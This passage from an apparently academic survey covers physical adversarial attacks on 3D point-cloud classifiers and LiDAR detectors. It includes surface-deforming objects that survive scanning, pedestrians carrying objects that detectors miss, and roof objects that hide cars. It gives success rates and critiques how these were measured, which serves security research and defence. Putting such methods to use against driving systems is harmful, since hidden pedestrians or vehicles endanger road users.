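In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker gives the classifier a table of points directly. An attacker who makes a physical object controls only the shape of its surface. A scanner then produces the table, and the order of the points, their density and the object's pose can change with every scan.

Let $M'$ be the altered surface, $s$ a random sampling of it, and $g$ the pose in which the scanner records it. A digital attack needs only one cloud that the classifier $f$ assigns to the wrong class $t$. A physical attack needs the probability

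$$\Pr_{g,s}\big[f(g\cdot s(M'))=t\big]$$

to be high. The error itself must therefore be nearly invariant to changes of order, pose and density.

Scanning rules out attacks like SI-Adv, because resampling the surface mostly removes shifts along it. For the attack to survive scanning, the attacker has to change the object's shape, and can then no longer argue that the cloud is just another sample of the same object.

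When an adversarial object must survive scanning, the classifier's invariance can help the attacker. Schuchardt and Günnemann use invariance to extend a correct prediction to every input that a permitted transformation can reach, but the same argument applies to a wrong prediction. If a network is exactly invariant to rotation and mislabels an object in one pose, it mislabels the object in every pose. PointNet is not invariant to rotation, so an attacker has to find a shape that it mislabels in many poses.

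### Bending without stretching

*Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Miao, Dong and colleagues, 2022) introduces an attack for this situation, called ε-ISO (epsilon-isometric). In the rotation attacks of Zhao and colleagues, "isometric" refers to rigid motions, which preserve the straight-line distance between any two points. Here it refers to surface isometries, which preserve only distances measured along the surface and so allow bending. Bending a one-metre strip of paper into a loop brings its ends together, but the path between them along the paper is still one metre long.

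An ε-isometric change also allows a little stretching. A short curve of length $\ell$ must end up with a length between $(1-n\varepsilon)\ell$ and $(1+n\varepsilon)\ell$, for some constant $n$. An attacker cannot check every curve, so Miao and colleagues use Gaussian curvature as a substitute. This is the product of the largest and smallest curvature at a point. It is zero on a flat sheet and on a cylinder, which bends in only one direction, and $1/r^2$ on a sphere of radius $r$. On a surface made of triangles, they compute it at each corner $v$ as

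$$K(v) = \frac{2\pi - \sum_i \theta_i}{A(v)},$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles that meet at $v$ and $A(v)$ is the area around it. On a flat surface the angles add up to 360 degrees, so $K$ is zero. At the corner of a cube they add up to only 270. The attack penalises the average squared change in $K$, and two further terms keep the surface smooth.

Miao and colleagues state a theorem that two surfaces are ε-isometric if their curvatures at corresponding points differ by less than ε. However, stretching a flat sheet to twice its length doubles distances along the stretch and leaves the curvature at zero. The theorem can cover this case only if $n$ is large enough to allow such stretching, and then it guarantees very little. The penalty still discourages bumps and spikes, because they change the curvature.

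Even an exact surface isometry can change an object's class. Rolling a flat tabletop into a tube preserves every distance along its surface, but the result is no longer a tabletop. The argument that the class stays the same therefore depends on the deformation being small, as it does for jitter.

### Searching for harmful transformations

The attack moves the corners of the triangles and draws points from the altered surface, so it doesn't depend on any particular set of points. To make the error persist under rotation, an attacker could average over random transformations, as in EOT. Miao and colleagues found that some transformations still defeated objects made this way. Their alternative, maxima over transformation (MaxOT), looks for the transformations that harm the attack most:

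$$\min_{M'}\;\max_{T^*\subset T}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\in T^*}\,J\big(f(\tau\cdot s(M')),\,t\big) + \beta\,R(M',M).$$

$T$ is the set of all transformations considered, and $T^*$ is a small subset of it. The loss $J$ is high when the network does not predict the attacker's target class $t$. $R$ contains the penalties on the shape, weighted by $\beta$. ART-Point uses the same kind of search for defense.

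The loss has many separate peaks, so MaxOT looks for several high-loss transformations instead of one. It chooses each starting point by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the losses measured so far to predict which untried transformations might give a higher loss. It then follows the gradient from there.

The table shows targeted attacks on ModelNet40 objects.

| Network | Success without rotations | Rotations, EOT | Rotations, MaxOT | Chamfer distance without rotations | Chamfer distance with MaxOT |
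|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 98.45% | 76.20% | 82.50% | 0.0031 | 0.0074 |
| PointNet++ | 99.58% | 74.28% | 84.14% | 0.0040 | 0.0094 |
| DGCNN | 84.16% | 65.72% | 72.40% | 0.0032 | 0.0067 |

MaxOT's success rate is 6 to 10 percentage points higher than EOT's, with almost the same deformation. But an attacker who doesn't control the pose needs the error to persist under rotation, and even with MaxOT, this requirement lowers the success rate by 12 to 16 points and more than doubles the Chamfer distance.

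### Printing and scanning

To test the attack physically, Miao and colleagues printed 50 objects altered with MaxOT and the 50 corresponding objects altered with EOT. They scanned them with an EinScan-SE desktop scanner and gave the resulting clouds to PointNet.

| Method | Digital success under rotations | Success after printing and scanning |
|---|---|---|
| EOT | 76.20% | 72.36% |
| MaxOT | 82.50% | 80.12% |

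The measured losses of 3.8 and 2.4 points are small but imprecise, because they come from only 50 objects. The published rates probably include several scans or samples of each object, since one result per object would make every rate a multiple of 2%. Repeated scans of the same object provide little information about other objects, so the uncertainty in a rate near 80% is still about 11 points either way. The true loss could therefore be several times larger, or zero. Scanning errors alone are unlikely to explain the successes, because an attack succeeded only if the network predicted one particular wrong class.

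How well digital success predicts physical success depends on what the digital test includes. In the targeted tests by Liu and Hu, GeoA3 fooled PointNet on up to 100% of the clouds when the attacker submitted the altered points directly. In the tests by Miao and colleagues, where the attacker had to rebuild a surface from the altered points and resample it, GeoA3 succeeded on only 19.65% of the objects and the KNN attack on 14.78%. Miao and colleagues attribute these low rates to errors in rebuilding the surface, so most of the loss occurred before any object was printed or scanned.

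For clean CAD models, success on one fixed cloud predicts success after scanning poorly. Success over new samples and rotations predicted it much better in this experiment. However, a desktop scanner records a small object at close range, under far better conditions than a sensor on a road.

*Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* also tests printed and rescanned objects against PointNet. It reports that some samples fooled the network but gives no success rate.

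### A second test of ε-ISO

The cage paper tested ε-ISO again digitally and found it much weaker against cleaning. The table gives success rates on PointNet.

| Cleaning method | Original test | Cage paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.81% | 98.66% |
| Simple random sampling | 79.85% | 65.80% |
| Statistical outlier removal | 85.42% | 18.64% |
| DUP-Net | 78.55% | 16.49% |
| IF-Defense | 60.51% | 13.57% |

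Zhang and colleagues found that PointNet with IF-Defense mislabelled about 16% of unaltered clouds, so a success rate of 13.57% may mean that the attack had no effect. The two papers may have used deformations of different sizes, which would explain part of the gap. Neither paper tested printed objects with a cleaning step, so the scanned success rate of 80% applies only to an undefended PointNet.

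Altered clouds made to fool PointNet also transferred poorly, fooling five other networks at rates from 12.5% to 30.5%. In the cage paper's comparison of five attacks, participants chose the ε-ISO version as the most plausible only 4.5% of the time. Small changes in curvature therefore don't guarantee that an object looks natural to people.

### How a LiDAR samples an object

A LiDAR on a car sends out laser beams at fixed angles. If neighbouring beams are an angle $\Delta$ apart (in radians), they are about $R\Delta$ apart when they reach an object at distance $R$. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a scanner with a vertical spacing of about 0.4 degrees. At that spacing, an object half a metre tall crosses about seven scan lines at 10 metres, three or four at 20 metres, and one or two at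 50 metres. Horizontal spacing grows with distance too, so the number of points falls roughly with the square of the distance, and at 50 metres the object has about a twenty-fifth of the points it had at 10.

Any detail smaller than the spacing between scan lines may fall between the beams. At 20 metres, the lines are 14 centimetres apart. The average shift in the attack by Xiang and colleagues, scaled up to a car 4.5 metres long, is about 2 centimetres.

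Occlusion removes more of the surface. A beam normally stops at the first solid surface it meets, so the scan lacks the far side of the object, which ModelNet40 includes, and anything hidden behind another object. Cheng and colleagues found that 2,898 of 28,742 labelled cars in the KITTI driving scans, about 10%, had ten points or fewer.

*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested attacks on two driving data sets, with objects grouped as nearer than 20 metres, 20 to 35 metres away, or 35 to 50. Nearby objects, which have more points, were harder to attack in most cases, but attacks that shift points worked about equally well at every distance. The attacks were digital, so the attacker could place points wherever the shifts allowed.

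### Pedestrians that detectors miss

Driving systems use detectors, which find objects in a whole scene and draw a box around each one. An attacker can therefore try to make an object go undetected instead of changing its label.

*OBJVanish* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this outdoors with a 128-beam LiDAR on a stationary vehicle. A program first searched in the CARLA driving simulator for combinations of a person and everyday objects that detectors missed. Five people then took part in the outdoor scenes, one of them carrying the chosen objects. An attack counted as successful if the detector drew no box around that person, or drew one that barely overlapped the correct box.

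| Condition | Success across six detectors |
|---|---|
| 128 beams, walking towards the vehicle | 81.6% to 90.6% |
| 32 beams, walking towards the vehicle | 90.6% to 96.2% |
| 128 beams, walking across its path | 72.0% to 83.2% |

Sparse sampling helped this attacker, because a detector with fewer points has less evidence that a person is there. It might hurt an attacker who wants one particular wrong label, because that attacker needs enough points to show the altered shape. Walking across the path reduced the success rate by 3.5 to 12.4 percentage points, perhaps because the sensor then saw the person from other sides. Weather and walking speed changed it by at most about three percentage points.

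The simulator somewhat overestimated the attack. Success against the detector PointRCNN was 94.6% in simulation and 85.2% outdoors at the comparable setting of 64 beams. In simulation, much of the effect did not seem to depend on careful optimisation. Random combinations of people and objects succeeded 71.0% of the time on average, compared with 87.7% for optimised ones. Detectors in the simulator also missed 4% to 24% of ordinary pedestrians, so the outdoor success rates would be easier to interpret alongside detection rates for the same people walking the same routes without the objects.

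This change is perceptible, since anyone can see that the person is carrying something. But the person is still obviously a person, so a detector that misses them makes an error.

Newer detectors may do better against such attacks. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) simulated attackers who interfere with the sensor to add or remove points in driving scenes. Models that scored higher on standard benchmarks tended to withstand removal better but were more vulnerable to added points.

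### Objects on car roofs

Work on adversarial objects for driving systems began around 2019, when Cao and colleagues simulated how laser beams strike a surface and used the simulation to design printable shapes that evaded detection. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020), Tu, Ren and colleagues designed a single object that could be placed on a vehicle's roof to hide the vehicle from a detector. They also reported a successful defence based on data augmentation. In 2024, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, in *AE-Morpher*, still described deceiving LiDAR detectors in the physical world as challenging.

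Cheng and colleagues compared optimised roof objects with the plain rounded shape from which the optimisation started. They optimised the objects on KITTI scans and also tested them in CARLA scenes. The table gives the percentage loss in each detector's average precision, a score that reflects both missed objects and false alarms.

| Detector | KITTI, plain | KITTI, optimised | CARLA, plain | CARLA, optimised |
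|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 15.3% | 35.2% | 48.3% | 56.3% |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5% | 32.0% | 41.2% | 38.7% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2% | 29.8% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| SECOND | 9.6% | 17.5% | 47.0% | 46.1% |

On KITTI, the optimised shape clearly did more damage than the plain one. In CARLA, the total damage was larger, but this advantage disappeared for three of the four detectors. For those three, any bulky object on the roof was enough to cause the damage. The optimised shape still did more damage to a fifth detector, PointPillars. In a CARLA scenario where another car cuts in, PointPillars scored 0.61 without an object, 0.58 with the plain shape and 0.33 with an optimised one.

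Without the plain shape for comparison, all the damage in CARLA would have seemed to come from the optimisation. Physical tests need the same comparison, since an unusual object may cause detection errors simply because the detector's training data contained nothing similar.

Cheng and colleagues printed one of their objects and report that it worked on a small car in front of a real LiDAR, but they present this as a demonstration, not a measurement. Their benchmark sets the reflectivity of every point to zero. A real LiDAR records how strongly each point reflects the laser, and many detectors use this value. An object with the right shape could therefore fail because of its material, which a test on clean CAD samples cannot show.
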